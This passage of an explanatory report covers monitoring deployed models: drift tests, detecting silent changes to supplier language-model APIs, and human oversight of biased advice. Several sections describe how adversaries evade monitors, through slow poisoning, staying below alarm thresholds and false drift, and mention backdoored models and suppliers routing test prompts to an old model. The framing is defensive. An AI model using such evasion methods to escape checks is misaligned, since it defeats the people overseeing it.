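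Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with *confidence sequences*. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives its guarantee only for a time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the bank checks, so extra checks do not make false alarms more likely.

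The test compares an upper limit for the model's original error rate with a lower limit for its current one. If the bank is confident that the original rate was at most 3.1% and tolerates an increase of 0.2 points, it raises an alarm when the lower limit for the current rate exceeds 3.3%. It can cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%, for example, by allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each limit. The test ignores harmless changes in the inputs and can process late labels in batches.

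If conditions vary, the current rate in this test is an average over all results so far, which can hide a late change. After a year at 3.0% and a year at 3.6%, the average is 3.3%. The bank can avoid this by starting a new test with each result, but it must then accept an occasional false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, a 2023 paper on such tests, shows that the expected delay in detecting a shift grows as the harm from the shift gets smaller.

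### Betting that something has changed

A *conformal test martingale* is another way to check after every case without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. The bank measures how strange each new case is, for example by the difference between the forecast and the outcome. It then calculates p, the share of reference cases that are at least as strange, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

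The bank then makes imaginary bets against this. It starts with $1, and each time it bets that p will be low, it multiplies its money by

1 − (p − 0.5)

A strange case with p = 0.1 increases the money by 40%, while an ordinary one with p = 0.9 reduces it by 40%. If nothing has changed, these bets make no profit on average. The chance that the money ever reaches $100 is then at most 1 in 100, so the bank can set its alarm at $100. If drift made every p equal to 0.3, the money would pass that level after 26 cases.

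The standard method can also raise an alarm when a change is harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis. The patients become younger, but their outcomes are easier to predict, so staff do not need a warning. The paper's *weighted* martingale adjusts the reference cases to match the new mix. Suppose the share of students among a bank's borrowers doubles from 10% to 20%. Each student in the reference data then gets a weight of 2, and everyone else gets a weight of 80 ÷ 90, or about 0.89. If borrowers of each kind behave as before and the weights are right, p is again equally likely to take any value, and the bets stop making a profit.

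Prinster and colleagues run a second martingale that uses only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, their system diagnoses covariate drift too large for the weights to correct. If only the weighted martingale does, it diagnoses concept drift. A bank could get the wrong diagnosis if both kinds of drift happened together. The bank still could not tell the recession from the crooked broker, because both are concept drift. It would also have to wait a year for the outcomes.

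In tests, the weighted martingale detected harmful changes faster than the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas when each was limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table gives the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm. The last two columns are for versions that allow occasional false alarms, at least 20,000 cases apart on average.

| Data | Martingale, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | Martingale, occasional false alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, occasional false alarms |
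|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The advantage was much smaller when both methods allowed occasional false alarms, and disappeared for bike hire. Podkopaev and Ramdas test for an increase in a chosen measure of harm, while a martingale can respond to any change in how strange the cases are. The delays apply to the changes in this experiment, so they do not show how long a bank would need to detect a 0.3-point rise in defaults.

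The guarantee for weighted martingales also assumes that a new case doesn't depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on which cases they were. Early versions of the paper left out this assumption. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem and explained that their main application meets the assumption.

### Estimating performance without labels

*Confidence-based performance estimation* uses the model's own probabilities in place of missing outcomes. Suppose a payment company lets 900 payments through with an estimated fraud risk of 1% each, and blocks 100 with an estimated risk of 70%. It can expect to miss 9 frauds and block 70, so it estimates that it catches

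70 ÷ (70 + 9) = 89%

of fraud, before any customer has complained. If more payments with middling scores arrive next month, the company can recalculate the figure without waiting for labels.

The estimate is right only if the model is *calibrated*, which means that about 1% of the payments it scores at 1% are fraudulent. If fraudsters change their methods and the true risk among the 900 payments rises to 3%, the company will miss 27 frauds and catch only 72%. But the model's scores have not changed, so the estimate stays at 89%. Solozobov points out that concept drift damages the calibration the method needs, and that the estimate is then usually too optimistic. In the bank, a manipulation that lowered every borrower's estimated risk by half a point would even make the expected default rate look better.

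A company can reduce this problem by checking calibration whenever labels arrive and by getting some labels early. For example, it could ask a random sample of customers each week whether they recognise their payments. The sample would have to be large enough to reveal a small error.

### Has the supplier changed its language model?

A firm that uses a supplier's language model through an online interface, or API, usually cannot inspect the model and may not know when the supplier changes it. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered standing instructions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. In the same year, technical faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected the faults.

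A customer can check for such a change by sending the same prompts at two different times and comparing the answers. But a language model's output is often partly random, so a different answer does not prove that the model has changed. The customer therefore needs to compare distributions of answers. *You've Changed* (2025) does this by applying the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to large samples of text.

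In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used MMD, measuring the similarity of two answers by how often they had the same token in the same position. They took about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, or about 250 answers from each model. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. False alarms would explain only one or two of these.

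Later methods need far fewer answers. Chauvin and colleagues use *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even if the model stays the same, so the test compares the averages of ten replies from each period. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one request an hour would cost about $0.14 a year and would provide the ten new replies for a comparison in ten hours.

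On a benchmark of small changes to five models, the log-probability test had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the method of Gao and colleagues and 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. The margins of error for the log-probability and algebra tests overlap, so the log-probability test's clearest advantage over the algebra test is its lower cost. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but did worse on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the model much less. The main obstacle to using it is that only 23% of the services that responded returned log probabilities.

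Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model by looking only at its answers. They set the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are, to zero, so that the model should always choose the most likely token. They then search for prompts where two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny variations in the computer's calculations can make the model give either one. If the supplier changes the model even slightly, one token usually becomes more likely and the other stops appearing.

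For most of the services they studied, finding each such prompt took fewer than 1,500 requests. The customer then collects 50 reference answers for each of five prompts, and each later check uses three answers per prompt, or 15 in total. If a prompt produces each of two tokens half the time, three answers will all match by chance one time in four. The test combines five prompts because the chance of this happening for all of them is only about 1 in 1,000. On a wider range of changes in nine models, the test had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.9. An hourly check would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But the team found suitable prompts for at most 78% of 131 commercial services, so some customers could not use this test.

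Both methods also found likely changes in commercial services. The log-probability test flagged 37 changes across 189 services in just over four months. Two suppliers did not answer the researchers' questions about earlier suspected changes, and two others declined to give details. The 2026 test flagged eight changes across 53 services in 23 days. One matched a supplier's public notice that it had replaced the model, but the team had no such confirmation for most of the others.

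If the model works as an agent, the customer can also check which tools it chooses. *AgentProv* (2026) sends the model standard tasks, records how often it picks each tool, and adds up the squared differences between these frequencies and a reference. This sum is the same simple form of MMD as in the debt example.

An alarm from any of these tests may have an innocent cause. The log-probability study found an average of 0.86 likely changes per service per year, and one supplier said it made changes regularly. The test cannot distinguish a new model from a hardware change or a planted backdoor. But fine-tuning a model to add a backdoor usually alters its ordinary answers slightly too, so the customer might detect the change without knowing the trigger. This would fail if the supplier recognised the test prompts and sent them to the old model.

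Comparing a model with its earlier answers will not reveal a bias that was there from the start. To find such a bias by comparison, the customer needs a trusted copy of the model, which is available only if the developer has published it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares one answer per prompt from the supplier with about 100 answers from a copy on the customer's own computers. If the developer has not published the model, the customer must look for bias in the answers themselves.

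## Do drift monitors catch deliberate manipulation?

A drift monitor can detect a manipulation only if the manipulation changes something the monitor measures. A monitor that tracks only applications cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged, as in the examples of the recession and the crooked broker. Collecting more applications would not help, because their distribution has not changed.

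The table applies this to four manipulations described earlier. The entries follow from how each example works, not from experiments.

| Manipulation | Inputs | Scores and decisions | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broker coaches 100 of 1,000 borrowers to file false payslips | No change | No change | Defaults rise from 2% to 3%, up to a year later |
| A gang sends 6,000 harmless payments | The category grows by 60% | The model unblocks the category after retraining | The fraud rate falls, but the number of frauds does not |
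| A rival's accomplices pose as nurses and default on 16 loans | 16 more nurses, on top of 1,000 | The bank refuses all nurses after retraining | None for the refused nurses |
| Someone alters the bank's computer to understate every risk by half a point | No change | Every score rises by 5 points at once | Defaults rise, up to a year later |

A bank that watches inputs, scores and outcomes has some chance of noticing each of these. It could find the altered computer within days, but only if the tampering began after the reference period.

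In a single-author preprint, Solozobov tested monitors that don't use outcomes on about six months of card payments. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, and the monitors compared each of the next five 30-day periods with those days. They tracked the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 features of the payments. To simulate covariate drift, Solozobov added random noise to three features. Mixed drift combined this noise with some flipped labels. For concept drift, Solozobov left the payments unchanged but relabelled more and more frauds as genuine, until the recorded fraud rate in the last period was 0.2% instead of 3.4%. The monitors responded to covariate and mixed drift in all five periods, but never to concept drift.

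The zero was inevitable because only the labels changed and the monitors do not read labels. The perfect results for the other two kinds of drift are less impressive than they look. Solozobov counted a detection when a combined health score was at least 0.05 lower than for the same period without the added drift, but a company has no drift-free copy of this month's payments to compare with.

The combined score also falls as the latest labels grow older, so in the last two periods it dropped below the study's limit of 0.5 even without added drift. With that limit as an alarm, the covariate drift would have changed whether the alarm went off in only two of the five periods, and the mixed drift in only one. Monitoring the payment features separately would have worked better, because their score fell sharply in every period with added noise. But the noise was crude, and someone trying to hide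 manipulation would probably make a less conspicuous change.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, repeated the test on 1.37 million Lending Club loans from an 11-year period. Simulated concept drift again had no effect on any monitor. In the later years, ordinary change alone pushed the combined alarm to its maximum, so a manipulation could not have raised it further. The individual measures could still distinguish added covariate drift from ordinary change. Solozobov also cites a study of supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. If staff learn to ignore such alarms, an adversary may not need to avoid triggering them.

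### Staying below the alarm level

Monitors that use outcomes can detect concept drift, but an adversary who knows their settings can keep the change small. In the CUSUM example, the running total grows steadily only if the default rate is above 3.15%. If an adversary raises the rate to exactly 3.15%, the total reaches the alarm threshold only by chance. With independent defaults, that takes about two years on average, compared with seven months for a rise to 3.3%.

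Because the first outcomes take a year to arrive, the alarm would come about three years after the manipulation began. By then the bank would have lost about $2.4 million, at $800,000 a year. The larger manipulation would set off the alarm after 19 months, when the bank had lost about $2.5 million. The adversary therefore gains about as much from the smaller manipulation and has much longer to disappear. The bank could reduce the allowance, but it would then get more false alarms.

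### Slow poisoning

If a monitor keeps updating its reference, an adversary can get past it by changing the data slowly. Suppose a payment company raises an alarm when the volume in a category is more than 10% above the previous month's. If a gang increases the volume by 5% a month, it will be 80% higher after a year without triggering an alarm. With a fixed reference, the alarm would sound in the second month, but it would also sound if honest business grew at the same rate. Naveiro's simulated attacker changed a supermarket's sales figures in a similar way.

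Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured how such poisoning affected a network traffic monitor. They used data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The monitor recorded traffic on 54 links every five minutes and was meant to detect floods of data intended to knock a service offline. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to learn, from past traffic, the four main patterns in how traffic on different links varied together. It raised an alarm when new traffic did not fit those patterns.

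The attacker controlled one site and, in the week before the planned attack, sent junk traffic along the route the attack would take. After training on this extra variation, the monitor treated large swings on that route as normal, so it was more likely to miss the later flood. On clean data, the monitor missed 4% of attacks. The miss rate doubled when the junk raised average traffic on the route's links by 4%, and reached 24% with a 10% rise. In a slower version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week and had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

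The most effective method added more junk when the first link was already busy, so the attacker needed to see the traffic there. Adding junk at random times worked less well. Letting the monitor learn more than four patterns did not fix the problem.

In 2009 the team published a defence called ANTIDOTE, which uses a version of PCA that extreme readings affect less. Ordinary PCA looks for the patterns with the largest variance. Variance squares each deviation from the average, so a few extreme readings count for a great deal. Suppose 100 readings each deviate by 1 unit, and an attacker makes 10 of them deviate by 10. The average squared deviation rises from 1 to

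(90 × 1² + 10 × 10²) ÷ 100 = 10.9

but the median deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE measures variation with medians, and the team reported that poisoning had much less effect on it. A median gives less protection if the attacker can alter most of the readings, as someone who raises traffic slowly and steadily might.

### A dispute about neural networks

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, argued that monitors based on neural networks can resist slow poisoning. They tested an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on data from a small-scale water treatment plant in Singapore. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar data well, so a large error suggests that something unusual has happened. In a typical attack, someone falsifies a sensor reading so that a full tank appears nearly empty, and the plant keeps filling it until it overflows.

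In Kravchik and Shabtai's tests, the attacker knew everything about the monitor, including when its operators would retrain it. The operators retrained it only on data that had not set off an alarm, so the attacker had to move the false readings towards the planned attack in small steps. Kravchik and Shabtai hid four of ten attacks, and only after reducing them to between a third and 70% of their original size. One of the four needed no false training data because the alarm threshold was too high to catch it, and a lower threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the monitor stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that such monitors are hard to fool because the readings have to be physically consistent with each other. For example, the water level in a tank depends on the flow into it.

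In their next study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai tried to hide seven attacks on the same plant. When the monitor examined very short sequences of readings, a simple method hid all seven. When the sequences were 15 times as long, the method still hid six. The attacker needed between 1 and 39 batches of false readings.

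Two of the attacks that extra sensors had stopped in 2020 later succeeded against a monitor that used the same four signals. The comparison is not exact, because the studies differed in how they recreated the attacks and measured their size. But the earlier resistance evidently depended on the details of the test, so a company should not rely on an autoencoder being hard to poison.

Kravchik and colleagues found that a lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder, and on this plant's data they could lower the threshold a good deal without causing false alarms. Longer sequences usually meant the attacker had to supply more false data, but they also slightly weakened the monitor's ordinary performance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of alarms that are right, fell from 0.846 to 0.824.

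In tests on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the monitor accept almost any attack. Real attackers have less time, because ordinary changes at a water plant make earlier poisoned data useless and a human operator may notice a long series of false readings. A bank's data might offer less protection than the plant's, since no physical law connects an applicant's income to their job title.

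### False drift

An adversary can also set off a monitor on purpose. In *false drift*, planted data makes it appear that conditions have changed, and the system retrains when it should not. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot recognise this, because they measure how different the new data is without examining what it contains.

False drift can make poisoning easier. Suppose a company trained its fraud model on 100,000 payments. When the drift detector raises an alarm, the company replaces the model with one trained on only the latest 2,000. To supply a tenth of the training data, a gang would have needed 10,000 payments for the old model but needs only 200 for the new one. The company could avoid this by keeping older payments in the training data, but the model would then adapt more slowly to a real change.

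False data can also do harm during a real change, because it pulls the model in the wrong direction and so the model takes longer to adapt. If the company pays analysts to label unusual cases, planted cases take up their time even when the analysts recognise every one as false.

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector to resist such attacks. It trains a small neural network to reconstruct typical records and their labels, then monitors the reconstruction errors for a change in trend. One safeguard reduces the influence of records that differ sharply from the rest. Another makes the network ignore fields that seem corrupted.

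The tests compared the new detector with five standard ones on 12 data streams, six of them artificial, each containing between 1 million and 9.6 million records. One attack gave 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label. The other planted 10 to 100 groups of 250 false records, with a consistent pattern within each group. The new detector came first on all 12 streams under both attacks. It also came first when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels. Without its two safeguards, it did only slightly better than the standard detectors, so the safeguards explain most of its advantage.

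The planted groups did more damage than the scattered wrong labels, although they contained far fewer records. A hundred groups made up 2.5% of the records in the smallest streams and about 0.3% in the largest. Korycki and Krawczyk report that under the heaviest attacks of this kind, models relying on the standard detectors did worse than random guessing.

The size of the new detector's advantage is uncertain. The study's formula for robustness measures a loss, so a lower number should be better, but its tables present higher numbers as better. The ranking is probably right, because the study describes the same order when comparing the models' accuracy.

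The attacks were also not designed to get past the new detector. Korycki and Krawczyk chose the records to relabel at random and made the false groups with standard data generators. They assume that an attacker supplies only a small part of the data, perhaps from time to time, while real change becomes more and more common. A broker who submits a few false applications every week for years might not fit that assumption. A real new group, such as immigrants with short credit histories, might resemble a false one, and a detector that ignored it would make the bank slower to adapt to honest customers.

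### Using more than one monitor or model

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that many common detectors that compare two windows of data have blind spots, so real drift can pass without triggering an alarm. Combining detectors can shrink these blind spots.

Kravchik and colleagues tested two autoencoders together on artificial signals. One examined short sequences and the other long ones, and either could raise an alarm. An attacker designed false data to get past both. The table shows how many batches of false data this took.

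| Size of the attack | Short sequences only | Long sequences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 62 |

The attacker still succeeded, but the 62 batches for the larger attack contained about six times as much data as the monitor's original training set. Supplying that much would take a long time, giving the operators more chances to notice. The test covered only two sizes of attack and one poisoning method, so the increase could be smaller for other sizes or methods.

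Solozobov also suggests comparing the predictions of models built independently, with different data or methods. If a supplier has planted a backdoor in the bank's model, a model from elsewhere should not have it, so the two may disagree about the doctored applications. This could reveal even a backdoor that was there from the start.

However, the total number of disagreements may reveal little about manipulation. Suppose two models normally disagree on 400 of 10,000 applications. Twenty doctored applications would raise the number to 420, but it often varies that much by chance. The bank would do better to examine the largest disagreements, such as when one model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 1% and the other at 12%.

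Disagreement between the models would not expose the crooked broker. If neither model changes, their disagreement rate depends only on the applications, so a change in P(Y|X) alone does not affect it. Solozobov rates the method as moderately able to detect such changes, but at least one model would have to learn from newer outcomes, and the bank waits a year for those. Solozobov acknowledges that models trained on the same biased data may make the same mistakes, and that running several models is expensive.

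According to Solozobov, the payment company Adyen already runs extra models alongside its main one to see where they disagree. But neither of Solozobov's studies tested whether this disagreement works as a warning signal, even for simulated drift without an adversary.

A firm could also check whether its errors are linked to its decisions. Suppose a trading system's forecasts are one point too high for the five stocks it buys and one point too low for the five it sells. The average error is

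(5 × 1 + 5 × (−1)) ÷ 10 = 0

so a monitor that tracks only the average error finds nothing. If the firm multiplies each error by 1 for a purchase and by −1 for a sale, the average becomes one point, and the pattern is obvious.

Such a link does not prove manipulation. A firm that buys the stocks with the highest forecasts will tend to choose ones whose forecasts are too high, even if every error is random. The firm would have to compare the link with its usual strength, and an adversary who strengthened the link slowly could shift that baseline too. The check is most useful in trading, where a firm can compare forecasts with prices within hours or days. It would help the bank less, because the bank learns outcomes late and does not see them for applicants it refused.

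## Do the people who use these systems notice systematic errors?

A loan officer who calls an employer can expose a false payslip that no monitoring of applications or scores would catch. This is one reason many organisations leave the final decision to a person, and why some laws require it.

A person needs evidence from outside a system to correct its mistakes. One business lender, described in *The Value of Man in AI Man*, has a loan officer interview the borrower online before accepting or changing the AI's recommendation. The officer also needs time to weigh that evidence, authority to disagree, and feedback that shows whether the officer or the system was correct. At the example bank, feedback on approved loans takes a year, and there is none on refused loans.

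Automation bias may lead people to follow a recommendation despite good evidence against it. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a system's advice after seeing it err, even though it is still more accurate than they are.

### Doctors with a biased assistant

In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice that was wrong in a consistent direction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants examined chest X-rays and case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers had deliberately trained some models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia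 as likely in anybody aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it came with an explanation. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%.

The explanations were heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model relied on. When the model was biased, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but this did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. A heatmap can reveal the fault only to someone who asks why a model looking for pneumonia would rely on bones. Explanations may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% with AI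 and explanations, but the gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

Each clinician in the Jabbour study saw only six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). They had little chance to notice that a model was always wrong about the same kind of patient.

### Recruiters and lenders

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied 528 people in the United States who chose job candidates online. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick more people from one group than the other.

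The researchers simulated the AI's advice. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs. The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs.

| Advice | Advice favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
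| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. Those who thought the advice was poor still moved towards it in some conditions, and hiring experience made no clear difference.

Because the candidates were equally qualified, nothing in their CVs contradicted the advice. The experiment therefore measures how far advice can sway a close decision, not whether people overlook clear evidence of an error. It is still relevant to the bank, where a half-point error changes the outcome only in close decisions, for applicants with a risk near the 5% limit. Their files give an officer little reason to prefer either answer.

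In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The bankers lent experimental money, and their pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers returned. One group received advice from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

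The professionals did not follow the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. But the advice changed whom they favoured. Those without AI tended to prefer women, while those with the biased AI tended to prefer men and discriminated against Italians. A reviewer who often ignores a system can still pass on some of its bias, because a small influence in one direction adds up over many decisions.

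Following this AI would have earned most participants more money, so they were not missing a factual error. The same is true in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), where people acting as loan officers decided on real $10,000 loans. They overrode the AI more often when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations appeared purely financial. A penalty for self-employed drivers with short phone contracts might not trouble an officer's conscience, so the officer might read the explanation and still let the penalty stand.

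### Beyond medicine and hiring

Most experiments with deliberately biased advice come from medicine and hiring. Experiments with fraud analysts, stock planners or police officers are hard to find, so the results may not carry over to them. A doctor can look at the X-ray, but a fraud analyst may see only the payment data that the model has already used. A stock planner learns within weeks whether a forecast was too low, and so might notice a bias that a loan officer would miss. Police patrols that follow bad advice can produce records that make the advice look correct.

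Research on courts provides some related evidence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges followed one pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure does not show how much the tool influenced them, because they might have made many of the same decisions without it.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested influence more directly with a field experiment on university admissions. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective US university, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The two scores differed for 73% of applicants. Among these, the chance of admission was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher score (standard error 0.33), a difference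 that could easily be due to chance.

The officers treated the score as one input among many and had evidence the models lacked, such as recommendation letters. If a bank's officers worked the same way, a biased score might do little harm even if nobody noticed the bias. But the result does not rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. About 4.0% of applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter. The two models also had almost the same average score, so the experiment did not test a bias that shifted everyone's score in the same direction.

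Police may resist such tools too. Lee and colleagues cite fieldwork by Brayne and Christin, who found that professionals in a large urban police department and a criminal court substantially resisted them. An officer who ignores the software is less exposed to its errors but will not necessarily notice them.

### Gross errors and small ones

People catch some individual mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

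Tian Lu found something similar in a field experiment with loan evaluators, which he describes in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, and the evaluators improved on it by correcting a small number of mistakes, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. They did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other. Seeing the reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent.

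A small systematic error offers no such clue. If a computer that has been tampered with lowers every estimate by half a percentage point, an applicant with a risk of 5.4% appears to have a risk of 4.9%. The stated reasons can still be true and consistent, and an officer who read the same file could reasonably reach either figure.

Loan officers would not notice the error from experience either. Suppose the bank's 53,000 loans a year are divided equally among 50 officers, so that each handles 1,060. An officer would expect about 32 defaults from a year's loans at a default rate of 3.0%, and about 35 at 3.3%. That difference is smaller than the normal year-to-year variation of five or six. To detect the change, the test described earlier needs 53,000 loans from before it and 53,000 from after it, and one officer would take 50 years to handle each set.

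A system that is usually right also makes people less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of US military cadets with the general public, cites a review by Lyell and Coiera. The review found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This helps an attacker who plants a backdoor, because the model gives good advice on every application that lacks the trigger.

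### Keeping reviewers alert

As a possible remedy, the bank could plant wrong recommendations in officers' work, see who objects, and correct the cases before they affect any applicant. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that this might keep officers alert, but the evidence is indirect because the finding concerns automation of varying accuracy, not planted errors.

By planting errors, the bank could at least measure how often officers catch them. If it planted 200 in a year and officers caught 120, it could estimate that they catch about 60% of such errors, give or take 7 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to errors as obvious as the planted ones, and nobody could fairly expect an officer to object to 4.9% in place of 5.4%. The method could also make officers too suspicious. If they wrongly overrode an extra 1% of the year's recommendations, they would make about 530 new mistakes.

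In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) conclude from earlier research that training people out of biased judgement mostly fails unless it is very extensive. In the hiring experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) presents the result as a 13% drop in bias. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the test's effect depended on the type of job, not on the AI's advice. The result is therefore poor evidence that such a test helps people resist a biased system.

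Showing how uncertain a prediction is might help officers decide which cases to examine. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested a related choice with 150 loan specialists. Some saw the AI's estimated probability, and others saw only whether its score was above or below 50%. Decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate with the simpler display than with the probability, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI. But this AI was not biased, and the specialists had no useful information that it lacked. If a model has been tampered with, a display that encourages people to follow its advice could do more harm. The simpler display would also hide how close an applicant was to the cutoff. A probability shows this, but tampering can falsify the probability too.

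A reviewer could also decide before seeing the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The key question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts changed their answer to this question to match the AI's. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change the rate of these wrong switches but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Deciding first clearly did not prevent automation bias, but these figures do not show whether it reduced the bias, because they include no experts who saw the advice from the start.

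### Pooling what reviewers see

First estimates have another use, because the bank can compare them with the model's scores across all its officers. Suppose the gap between an officer's estimate and the model's has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Over 900 applications with independent gaps, the average varies by chance by only

3 ÷ √900 = 0.1 points

If somebody then lowers all the model's estimates by half a point, the average gap changes by five times that amount. The bank could notice this within weeks, without waiting for loans to default. It would need to know the usual gap, because the officers' own estimates may be consistently too high or too low. The comparison would also not reveal the crooked broker if the officers relied on the same false payslips as the model.

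The bank can pool overrides in the same way. Suppose each of the 50 officers reviews 40 self-employed applicants a year and normally overrides the model in two of these cases (5%). A manipulation then makes the model too harsh on this group. The officers find a few more refusals odd and now override 8% of its recommendations.

| | Applications | Usual overrides | Overrides after the manipulation |
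|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 40 | 2 | About 3 |
| All 50 officers | 2,000 | 100 | 160 |

An officer would make three or more overrides by chance in about one year in three, so no individual would see anything unusual. The total for all officers normally varies by only about 10, so a rise of 60 would be obvious. The bank should count changes from refusal to approval separately from changes from approval to refusal, because the two could cancel out in an average.

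A rise in overrides does not prove that the model is wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode even a fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and they suggest reviewing overrides for bias. Lee and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones.

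Knowing the reasons for the overrides would help to distinguish these explanations, but busy staff may not record them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million alerts that staff had overridden at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of these overrides. They typed an explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter.

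Complaints from the public can reveal a pattern too, if somebody adds them up. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems deal only with individual incidents. It contrasts them with the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines, where the concern is a pattern across reports rather than any single one. Similarly, a bank that added up its complaints about refusals might find that nurses file 10% of them but make up only 2% of applicants.

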